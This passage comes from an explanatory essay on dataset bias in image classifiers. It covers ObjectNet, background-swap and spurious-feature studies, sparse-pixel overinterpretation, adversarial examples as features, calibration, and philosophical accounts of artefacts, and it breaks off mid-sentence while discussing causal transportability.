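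Saleknia and Sabokrou took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to identify which dataset a picture came from, using 10,000 pictures from each dataset. The networks scored between 84.2% and 86.5%. They then tested the networks on computer-generated textures with no recognisable content, 1,000 at each of two sizes. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp and 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel ones to CC. This is good evidence that an image's original size can affect the prediction, but it doesn't show how much size matters in photographs, which contain other clues.

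In another experiment, they shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, which makes the resizing traces more alike. They also trained networks on *residual images*. To make one, they resized a picture to 224 by 224, resized it back to its original dimensions, and took the difference between the result and the original.

| Network | Usual resizing | Two-step resizing | Residual images |
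|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 68.4% | 89.4% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 88.9% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that a supervised classifier will exploit any difference between datasets, so removing one trace only pushes it towards another. They propose measuring differences in content without training on the dataset names:

1. Compute each picture's embedding with DINOv2, which they expect to respond mainly to content.
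2. Compress the embeddings to 20 numbers.
3. Sort the pictures into three clusters of similar embeddings, using a standard method called k-means.
4. Pair each cluster with a dataset in the way that gives the most matches, and count them.

The clusters matched the datasets for 46.95% of the pictures. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better, although they raised the score on CIFAR-10's ten object classes from 81.8% to 96.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou call 46.95% near chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

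### How far the challenge goes

Two-step resizing removes real detail along with the traces, because a picture of 112 by 112 pixels has a quarter as many pixels as one of 224 by 224. Some traces also survive it, as Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge. The drop of 13 to 18 points therefore does not measure how much the resizing traces contributed. The networks still scored about 70%, more than twice the chance rate.

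Liu and He's pictures lost even more detail at 64 by 64 pixels, but accuracy fell by only about six points, to 78.4%. They used a hundred times as many training pictures, which may have let the network learn differences in content that 10,000 pictures per dataset are too few to reveal. The two teams also trained and resized differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that more training pictures help because they give the network a more accurate estimate of each dataset's resolution profile. But their plots show that 2,000 pictures reproduce CC's profile almost perfectly, whereas the accuracy of Liu and He's network rose by 12 points between 10,000 and a million pictures per dataset. A network may need many more examples to learn to detect resizing than a researcher needs to plot a profile, but it could also have been learning about rarer kinds of content.

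The residual images don't isolate resizing either. A 640-pixel picture loses fine detail when it is shrunk to 224 pixels, so its residual contains that detail, including the edges of objects. A 100-pixel picture loses very little when it is enlarged and shrunk again, so its residual should be almost blank. This difference makes the original size easier to detect, which could explain why accuracy rose, but the residuals also keep some of the content. Zeng and colleagues' networks reached 79.2% accuracy on fine detail and 73.2% on outlines alone.

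The weak clusters don't rule out large differences in content. Suppose two collections each contain 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of mugs, all with a white background in one collection and all with grass in the other. If the embeddings differ more between dogs and mugs than between backgrounds, k-means will put the dogs in one cluster and the mugs in the other. Half of each cluster will then come from each collection, so the match is 50%, which is chance. A classifier that used the background, which is visible content rather than a trace of file processing, would be right every time.

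When Saleknia and Sabokrou fitted a linear probe to the same DINOv2 embeddings, it identified the source 66.91% of the time, so the embeddings held much more information about the source than the clusters revealed. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), a study from another field, suggests a similar reason why a supervised classifier identified the subject of a model's training data when clustering in earlier work had largely failed: the embeddings contained the information but varied mainly in other ways.

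The probe may have used resizing traces too. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with software that adds plausible detail, then used a probe to tell the enlarged images from the originals. The probe was right 76.6% of the time, while clustering did no better than chance, at 50.0%. So DINOv2 embeddings contain traces of processing, but clustering did not separate images by them in this test. Clustering can also miss a difference in content if other differences are larger.

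The clusters do differ somewhat in content. Of the pictures whose cluster matched their dataset, about 85% fitted a theme: people and indoor scenes for CC, commercial images for DataComp, and outdoor scenes for YFCC. This figure describes the clusters better than the datasets, because the researchers chose the themes after looking at correctly clustered pictures. An outdoor picture from CC would probably have been placed in the YFCC cluster and so not counted. Still, the themes agree with what Zeng and colleagues found by other methods.

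The experiments show that the three collections differ in both content and file size, and that networks can use either. The experiments don't show how much each contributes to the 84.7% accuracy. A better test would use pictures with the same original dimensions from each collection, so that size could not predict the source. Neither Liu and He nor Saleknia and Sabokrou ran such a test.

### From naming datasets to naming objects

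A network trained to name an image's dataset benefits from any sign of the source. An object classifier benefits from these signs only where they help it predict the label. Suppose a classifier trains on YFCC and DataComp together, and one third of the vessels with a certain ambiguous shape are labelled "cup" in each dataset. Detecting the source then doesn't help it label those vessels, however easy the source is to detect. If the share were one half in YFCC and one fifth in DataComp, detecting the source would help. A classifier trained on DataComp alone gains nothing from recognising DataComp, although it might gain from recognising which websites the images came from.

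In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) identified which of four collections chest X-rays came from, with 99.3% accuracy. They did not test whether a diagnostic network relied on the source. Zech and colleagues came close to testing this with their pneumonia networks.

*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers trained classifiers on only a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture in several object-recognition datasets. The classifiers predicted the object label better than chance in every dataset, and the effect was larger for pictures taken in controlled settings than for those from the web. These datasets therefore contain cues other than the object that predict the label. A classifier that can also see the object may give those cues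 little weight, though, because it doesn't have to rely on them.

The difference that lets a network easily tell two datasets apart may not be the one that lowers an object classifier's accuracy. Liu and He trained a network on 8,000 pictures each from ImageNet's validation set and ImageNetV2, and it identified the source of new pictures 81.8% of the time. This may be partly because ImageNetV2 comes entirely from Flickr, while ImageNet's makers also used other search engines. Yet Engstrom and colleagues traced most of object classifiers' drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to how clearly its pictures show the labelled object.

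## ObjectNet and the habits of photographers

ImageNet and ImageNetV2 both consist of photographs that people chose to put online, so both reflect the same photographic habits, and comparing the two datasets cannot reveal them. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front or slightly to one side, in a room where chairs belong. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out that people post pictures on Flickr because they want others to see them, so the pictures leave out many backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions. A test set from the same websites leaves out the same things, so a classifier that fails on overturned chairs loses almost no accuracy on it.

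### Fingers as evidence of a fish

The tench, a large fish, is one of ImageNet's classes. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, came across a habit of anglers while testing BagNet, a network that they had designed to make its decisions easy to trace. BagNet computes class scores for each small patch of a picture separately, then averages them:

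ℓ(y) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(y),

where ℓᵢ(y) is the score of patch i for class y and N is the number of patches. Nothing else affects the output, so the researchers could see exactly how much each patch contributed.

In the validation pictures, the patches that BagNet scored highest for the tench often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people typically hold the fish up like a trophy. BagNet recognised grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck.

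BagNet had to rely on such details, since its patches were at most 33 by 33 pixels and it ignored how they were arranged. It still put the right label among its top five for 87.6% of pictures. Covering the patches that mattered most to BagNet also lowered the confidence of ordinary networks, so they seem to use similar parts of the picture. That test used ImageNet pictures in general, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on fingers to identify a tench.

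The habit also affects networks that make pictures. The blog AI Weirdness shows pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, made for "tench". In them, people with far too many fingers hold something green and speckled, and the people are clearer than the fish.

### Photographs taken to order

To get pictures without these habits, Barbu and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. The procedure had four steps:

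1. The worker chose an object from a list of ten. The list described objects in words, so that no example picture would influence the choice.
2. The program assigned a room, a camera angle and a rotation at random. There were four kinds of room (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three angles (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 rotations.
3. An animation showed a box turning from the object's usual position to the assigned one. The box stayed on the phone's screen while the worker lined up the object with it.
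4. The worker took the picture and confirmed that it showed the right object and was not too blurry.

5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and the team checked each one and kept 50,000. They removed 23% because workers who didn't have the object photographed a screen instead. The checkers rejected only pictures that clearly broke the rules, so they did not favour clear views as ImageNet's annotators had.

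ObjectNet has 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best network of 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of these 113 classes than on ImageNet's pictures. A ResNet-152 was right 29% of the time. It recognised drills, plungers and safety pins in 60% to 80% of pictures, but plates, pitchers and French presses in fewer than 5%. Seven people identified the objects in the pictures with about 95% accuracy, although their task was easier than giving the one label counted as correct.

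Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random rooms, angles and rotations. For each class, they ranked the rooms by the ResNet-152's accuracy. On average, accuracy was about 15 points higher in a class's best room than in its worst. The same comparison gave a gap of 15 points for camera angles and 20 for rotations.

Ranking rooms by accuracy within each class produces a gap between the best and worst even if the room has no effect. A class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. If a network were 29% likely to be right in every room, chance alone would put the best of four rooms about 15 points above the worst. The effect is smaller for classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong, but much of the reported gap between rooms could still be due to chance. With three angles, chance would produce a gap of about ten points, so the evidence that angle matters is slightly stronger.

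The team also retrained the ResNet-152's last layer on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 percentage points. Barbu and colleagues conclude that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, not because its pictures look unfamiliar in a way a network could quickly learn. But they retrained only the last layer, so the test shows that the encoder did not separate these objects well but does not show why.

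The workers' phones, lighting and possessions also differed from those used for ImageNet's pictures. A second set of pictures from the same homes, with every object in its usual place and position, would have separated the effects of these differences from those of the controls, but Barbu and colleagues did not collect one.

### What cropping recovers

Many ObjectNet pictures show several objects, and a network that labels the table instead of the mug on it is marked wrong. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) argued that Barbu and colleagues had confused recognising an object with finding it. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures of the shared classes, then gave networks only the contents of the box.

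Accuracy on the cropped pictures was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original paper, but still 25 to 35 points lower than on ImageNet. When Borji also ran the whole pictures through his own code, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. That comparison is fairer because only the crop changed, but his scores on whole pictures were lower than those in the original paper, possibly because he did not average over altered versions of each picture. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

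Part of the original drop therefore came from clutter and small objects. A network that names another object in the scene has still recognised something in it, so this part of the drop is little evidence against the object-recognition reading. Cropping also enlarges the object, which helps networks whose training crops made objects look large. But the crop gives the network extra help, because the person who drew the box knew the answer.

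The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as rotation, angle, lighting or unusual examples of a class. Borji also judged many ObjectNet pictures to be hard even for people, and found that pictures that are easy for people tend to be easy for networks too. Some of the remaining errors may therefore occur because the pictures don't show enough of the object.

### Swapping backgrounds

ObjectNet changes the background along with other features of the image, whereas Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed only the background in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and used a program to cut the objects out of the pictures.

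Background-only pictures had the whole box around the object removed and the gap filled with copies of a strip of the background. Networks trained on these pictures classified 40% to 50% of new pictures correctly, compared with 11% by chance. Some of that accuracy came from the size of the removed box, because a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on background-only pictures.

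The team also pasted each object onto the background of another picture, from either the same class or a random class. Both versions have the rough edges that cutting and pasting leaves, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. The table shows results for five networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| ImageNet accuracy | Original pictures, nine classes | Background only | Background from same class | Background from random class | Difference |
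|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| 77.2% | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| 77.6% | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| 78.5% | 95.8% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points |
| 80.0% | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 points |

More accurate networks tended to classify bare backgrounds better, yet misleading backgrounds harmed them less. They were better at using both the object and its surroundings, and gave the object more weight when the two disagreed. These networks lost more accuracy when an object was moved to another background of the same class than when the background was then changed to one from a random class. Comparing only original pictures with random backgrounds would therefore overstate the background's effect, because the drop in accuracy came partly from the cutting and pasting.

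Backgrounds chosen to mislead the network were much more effective. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found at least one background that made a network name the background's class. That figure reflects the worst case among many backgrounds, for a network trained on only the nine broad classes. A ResNet-50 trained that way lost 14.3 points on random backgrounds, while one trained on all of ImageNet lost 6.0. Having more pictures or finer classes explained little of that difference.

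Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. This network was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original pictures when tested on new pictures with random backgrounds, but less accurate on ordinary pictures. On backgrounds alone, its accuracy was only about 15%. The cup-and-mug arithmetic predicts all three results.

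### Bird feeders without birds

In 2023, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for things other than the object that were enough to trigger its label. For each class, they split a network's score into separate contributions:

ℓ(y) = constant + Σ αⱼ,

where each αⱼ measures a pattern that varies among the class's training pictures. A person then looked at ten patterns per class, together with the training pictures that showed each one most strongly, and marked those that came mainly from something else. After a second person had checked the results, 322 patterns in 230 classes remained. The whole search took about 13 hours of labelling.

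In the "hummingbird" class, 15% of the training pictures clearly show a bird feeder. Such feeders appear in no other class, so a picture with a feeder almost certainly has the label "hummingbird". Four networks labelled photographs of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". They also labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus as koalas.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include no correct label for an empty feeder, so "hummingbird" may be the best one available to a classifier limited to those classes. But the networks also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the classes. That mistake is hard to explain under the object-recognition reading but easy to explain under the conditional-probability reading.

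Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such misleading pictures for each of 100 patterns. They used the AUC, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well a classifier's score for a class separated these pictures from test pictures that really showed the class. A ConvNeXt trained only on the 1,000 classes averaged 0.803. A version trained first on the full ImageNet collection, which has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, reached 0.910, and one pretrained on LAION's web pictures reached 0.879. More varied training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers selected pictures that fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores do not measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

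Zeroing the positive contributions of the marked patterns raised the AUC of the network used for the search from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the correct answers it lost had probably been right for the wrong reason, since in classes such as "puck" the object is often missing from the cropped test picture.

### ObjectNet scores in 2025

The gap that Barbu and colleagues reported has largely closed. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya, Huang and colleagues tested their own contrastive vision-language models and Google's SigLIP 2 models by comparing each picture with the class names.

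| Model | Size of image encoder (parameters) | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
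| SigLIP 2 g | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

Choosing among 113 names is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, so these scores are not directly comparable with the ResNet-152's 29%. *DINOv3* (2025) used a test closer to the 2019 one, because it fitted linear probes to frozen encoders using only ImageNet's labelled pictures. The largest Perception Encoder scored 80.2% on ObjectNet, DINOv3 79.0% and SigLIP 2 78.6%. DINOv2, from 2023, scored 66.4%.

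These results are good evidence that the models were recognising the objects themselves. ObjectNet assigned rooms, angles and rotations at random, so they revealed little about an object's class. The probes had learned the label "chair" from ImageNet's mostly upright chairs, and they could apply it to chairs in other positions only if the encoder gave similar embeddings to both kinds of image. Some clues remain, since people are more likely to hold certain objects and some objects are hard to turn, but they seem too weak to explain scores near 80%.

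The encoders had learned from far more than ImageNet. Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion web pictures with alt text and on 22 million videos. That collection must contain many mugs on bathroom floors and chairs on their sides. If so, ObjectNet's conditions are not new to these models, and a good estimate of p(y | x) under the new pipeline would also score well. The earlier finding that the choice of pictures explains most of CLIP's robustness supports this alternative.

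But broader data can't be the whole explanation. The three Perception Encoder models learned from the same web collection, yet the largest scored 16 points higher than the smallest on ObjectNet and seven points higher on ImageNet. The larger models also received pictures at higher resolution, which should help with the small objects that Borji's crops enlarged. In a separate experiment on a fixed set of 2.3 billion pictures, stronger random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirroring added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Size alone isn't enough either. Web-DINO, like DINOv3, is a self-supervised encoder with seven billion parameters, but it scored 69.7% in the linear-probe test, nine points less than DINOv3. The two models differ in both data and training method.

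If the models depend on having seen similar pictures, they should still do worse in conditions that people rarely photograph. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested this with linear probes on two collections of objects seen from many angles. With CLIP's encoder, accuracy fell from 89.6% on ordinary views to 74.0% on unusual ones in one collection, and from 98.8% to 95.2% in the other. It fell further, to 63.2% and 77.5%, on "accidental" views, which hide an object's shape, as when a mug seen from directly below looks like a disc. People also struggle with accidental views, so the drop on unusual ones is more informative. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes on new backgrounds and found that CLIP's accuracy fell there too. But artificial backgrounds may cause problems of their own, as Xiao and colleagues' pasted pictures did.

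CLIP is older and weaker than the models in the table, so newer models may show smaller drops. A more decisive experiment would remove every picture of an overturned chair from a web collection, keep the overturned tables and stools, and train a new encoder on the rest. The encoder should do badly on overturned chairs if it depends on having seen each object in each position, but almost as well as one trained on the full collection if it has learned how objects in general look when they turn over.

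## Conditional probabilities or object recognition

A model that labels an overturned chair correctly has a useful ability, but its training rewarded it only for predicting labels. If a bathroom tile or a compression pattern predicts the label as well as a chair leg does, using it lowers the loss just as much. This is the main argument for the conditional-probability reading. Two groups have tried to show how much networks use clues that mean nothing to people.

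### Fifty-one pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks could still label CIFAR-10 pictures with 95% of the pixels removed. They masked each picture one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced a trained network's confidence in its answer, until 5% were left (about 51 of 1,024). They then trained new networks on the masked training pictures and tested them on masked test pictures. For comparison, they did the same with pixels chosen at random.

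| Network | Whole pictures | 5% of pixels, chosen by a network | 5% of pixels, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The middle column is less surprising than it looks, because the choice of pixels can reveal the first network's prediction. If that network tends to keep certain corners whenever it predicts "ship", a second network can learn to detect those corners. The paper's figures suggest that something like this happened, since accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels. A ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, more than it scores on whole pictures and almost as much as the ResNet18 does. A ResNet18 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet20 scored only 92.5%.

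A random choice of pixels cannot encode the answer, so the last column is safer evidence. There, 51 scattered pixels give about five times the accuracy of guessing. Some of that must come from colour, since blue pixels suggest a ship or an airplane. Four people who saw the pixels the network chose from 100 pictures got 19.2% right, but they had no masked examples to learn from.

Carter and colleagues searched ImageNet pictures for small sets of pixels that kept a trained network at least 90% confident. On average, 9% of the picture was enough, and the pixels clustered near the borders. Some of them showed the object's surroundings. For a pizza, they lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

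### Wrong labels that teach the right ones

An *adversarial example* is a picture altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a network labels it differently. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change patterns that predict the label. Many researchers had previously regarded such examples as flaws in the networks.

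*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each picture. Suppose dogs and cats can be told apart by the shape of their ears or by a fine pattern in their fur, and the average of y · f(x) is 0.6 for both features. If tiny changes to the pixels can lower the average by 0.1 for the ears and by 2 for the fur, the worst-case averages are 0.5 and −1.4. Both features are useful, and ordinary training rewards them equally, but only the ear shape is robust.

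To show that non-robust features are enough to classify real pictures, they ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Give each training picture a new label, and alter the picture slightly until the network agrees with it. A photograph of a dog might now count as a cat.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures with their new labels.
4. Test it on unaltered pictures with the original kind of label.

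One version assigned the new labels at random. The other gave every picture of a class the same new label, so all dogs might be labelled as horses. The table gives accuracy in the last step. The ImageNet column uses a restricted set of classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

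The last row is the strongest evidence that the network learned from the alterations, which people cannot see. A network that had learned to call anything dog-shaped a horse would get every real dog wrong. To recognise real dogs, it must have learned from the alterations instead.

### What the relabelling experiment can support

Several researchers published replies in *Distill*. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the alterations had also added faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier limited to robust features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the set with random labels, where guessing gives 10%. After training on the other set, it scored 6.8%. The result with random labels is therefore partly due to robust features, but the result from the other, stricter set still holds.

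Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made image alterations that fooled one network without fooling ten others trained for the same task. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas the usual kind of alteration did so 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the altered images with the new labels scored 2.5% on the original labels. So some adversarial examples exploit the quirks of a single network. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted this and said they had never meant to explain all adversarial examples.

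*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations were unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace also had a network that could read digits label pictures of clothes as digits. A second network trained on the clothes with these labels then read real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace's explanation is that the labels carry information about the network that produced them.

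Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own point. The second network could do well on real pictures only because the first had learned features that work on them. They added that one might think of ordinary training as passing on the features used by the people who labelled the data. This fits the conditional-probability reading, because it implies that the network learns something about the labellers.

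Later work has cast doubt on these features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use in several kinds of self-supervised training, and called them shortcuts tied to one way of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An adversary can slightly change many overlapping features at once until the small effects add up. On this account, the altered pictures teach a new network because they contain mixed-up parts of useful features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no explanation is widely accepted.

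Even if the 2019 account is right, a feature's robustness does not determine where it comes from. A non-robust feature may be part of the object, like the fine pattern of a dog's fur, or come from the pipeline, like a camera's noise pattern. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because its test pictures came from the same collections as its training pictures. It supports the claim that training rewards any predictive signal, but it does not show how much of that signal comes from the pipeline.

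### Are the outputs good probabilities?

If a network's outputs are estimates of probability, they should be accurate. In 2017, Guo and colleagues pointed out that convolutional networks are overconfident, so answers given with 99% confidence are right less than 99% of the time. One measure of such errors, the *expected calibration error*, groups test images by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of images. Carter and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 3.9% for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

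They then applied *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a network's scores by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for mug, cup and bowl give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scaling never changes the order of the classes. They fitted T on half of the test pictures, and the calibration error on the other half fell to 0.9%. Most of the miscalibration was therefore general overconfidence that a single number could correct.

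Poor calibration does not support the object-recognition reading, because that reading also treats the outputs as degrees of confidence. Good calibration would not settle which reading is right either. In the cup-and-mug dataset, a classifier that gives every ambiguous vessel a 1/3 chance of being a cup is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that detects the camera and answers 2/3 or 1/9. Both also lose their guarantee of calibration when the pipeline changes, as the pneumonia network from Mount Sinai did with another hospital's patients.

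### What the training pictures leave open

A more serious objection is that p(y | x) is undefined for pictures that the pipeline never produces. When test pictures were masked to keep only the 5% of pixels that one ResNet18 had selected, that network labelled them with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but a different random start, labelled the same masked pictures with only 25.8% accuracy. Neither had trained on masked pictures. The training data had not determined how the networks would behave on such pictures, which researchers call *underspecification*.

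Networks can also get the conditional probabilities wrong on ordinary pictures. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 to tell white squares from black ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong, so the best output for "white" on a white square is 0.9. After one pass through the data, the network was hard to fool with small changes to the pixels. Further training brought it to 99.9% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its classification of almost every test picture, although the pixel values for white and black differ by 2. The network had memorised labelling errors that a good estimate of the probability would have averaged out.

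The conditional-probability reading can explain why augmentation affects shape and texture bias, because augmentation changes the pictures that a network trains on and so counts as part of the pipeline. It explains the effect of the network's design less well, because two designs can fit the same labelled pictures equally well but classify other pictures differently, and the reading gives no basis for deciding which is right.

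*"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (Davis, 2024) has the same gap and takes a similar view of neural networks in general. Davis compares training a network to fitting a line through points. A digit classifier is a function fitted to pairs of pictures and labels, and a loss function is meaningful only once we specify the data it applies to. Davis writes that "the model is the dataset", so anyone surprised by a network should examine its training data more closely.

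A reader objected in the comments that many curves pass through the same points. Training seems to favour simple curves, but nobody has a definition of "simple" that predicts what networks will learn. Networks have trouble learning whether the digits at a few fixed positions in a long string of zeros and ones add up to an odd number when some of the labels are wrong, although a tiny circuit can compute it. Yet they have learned to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem scientists had failed to solve for decades. Davis's advice still holds, because the data limit what a network can learn, but the objection shows that inspecting the data isn't enough to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar picture.

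### Models that carry over

Some networks behave sensibly on unfamiliar pictures, and the ObjectNet scores near 80% are the best example so far. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, another essay by Davis, asks whether a classifier has learned to recognise birds or some odd set of images that happens to overlap with birds, and describes work suggesting that it has learned to recognise birds. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used *adversarial training*, which alters each training picture to raise the loss as much as possible within a set limit, then trains the network to lower the loss on the altered picture. Afterwards they searched for small changes that would still make the network change its answer. These changes also altered what people saw when they viewed the pictures briefly, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The networks and the viewers seem to have shared some boundaries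 between animals.

This is good evidence of recognition, but it comes from a different training objective. Minimising the worst loss near each picture penalises a network for using non-robust patterns even where they predict the label, so its best output is no longer p(y | x) and the derivation does not apply. Adversarial training also does not make a network use the whole object. Carter and colleagues tested one such network on CIFAR-10 and found that it also gave confident answers from small sets of pixels that looked like nonsense.

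### When the object is the best clue

Recognising the object may be the best way to predict its label. If so, the conditional-probability reading would be true but uninteresting, because a good estimator would have to recognise objects. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Suppose a vessel's shape makes it 1,000 times as likely to be a mug as a cup. The studio camera's trace, which multiplies the odds of a cup by four, lowers the odds of a mug to 250 to 1. The output for "mug" drops from 0.999 to 0.996, and the prediction stays the same. Traces have the most effect when the object is hard to make out.

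But a network does not always learn a clue that is sufficient to predict the label. In the shampoo-bottle study, the batch code and the phone each identified the manufacturer, and the networks learned the phone. In the stricter relabelling experiment, the visible object and the faint alteration both predict the new label during training, but they point to different answers on unaltered test pictures. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with one standard type of alteration, the new network's answer matched the faint patterns for 33.2% of pictures and the visible object for 27.3%. With another type, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. The networks had learned both clues, in proportions that depended on the type of alteration.

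### Artefacts and real patterns

Philosophers of science have long discussed a version of this problem. All emeralds found so far are green, but they are also "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both words equally well, yet people expect the next emerald to be green. Willard Quine suggested that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what follows if a network, which has no such history, finds patterns that predict well but that people cannot perceive.

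One answer is that the patterns are real but hard for people to see. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to people may look vivid to birds. But Buckner warns against assuming that every pattern that isn't noise is a property of the object itself. A viewer can use a lens flare to work out where the light was, even though the flare was not an object in the scene. In mathematics, the *Gibbs phenomenon* occurs when a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden step and overshoots near the edge. The overshoot can be used to locate the step but not to measure its height. Such *artefacts* come from the way an instrument or method processes its input, and they can be useful for prediction.

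Whether something is an artefact depends partly on what we want to know. A JPEG pattern can be evidence of which website a picture came from, but it is an artefact if we only want to know whether the picture shows a mug. This point fits the pipeline cases well, although Buckner is mainly concerned with artefacts that the network itself creates.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers could trace each kind of feature to the design choice that produces it. They could also check whether several learning methods find the same feature in the same data, but this would not catch a trace left by the pipeline, because every method would encounter it. Varying the cameras and websites that supply the images would be more useful. Third, researchers could intervene on a feature to see whether the thing it predicts changes. A migraine aura that came on whenever Buckner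 cycled through a certain forest predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the aura would not have changed the forest. Similarly, recompressing a photograph of a mug does not change the mug.

### Predictions that survive a change of process

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, tried to build intervention into the classifier. In their causal graph, the concept (say, a waterbird) affects both the picture (X) and the label (Y). Nuisances such as the background also affect the picture, and the picture affects the label because an annotator looks at it. If birds appear against different backgrounds in a new setting, P(Y | X) changes. P(Y | do(X)), the probability of a label when someone sets the pixels by hand, stays the same as long as the labelling process does.

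The difficulty is that ordinary pictures and labels do not determine P(Y | do(X)). Mao and colleagues therefore assume that each picture splits into causal factors, such as the bird's shape, and low-level patterns that may be linked to the label by accident. They also assume that an embedding r keeps all the causal factors, and that a suitable network will take those factors from r and the low-level patterns from a second picture x′. They then compute

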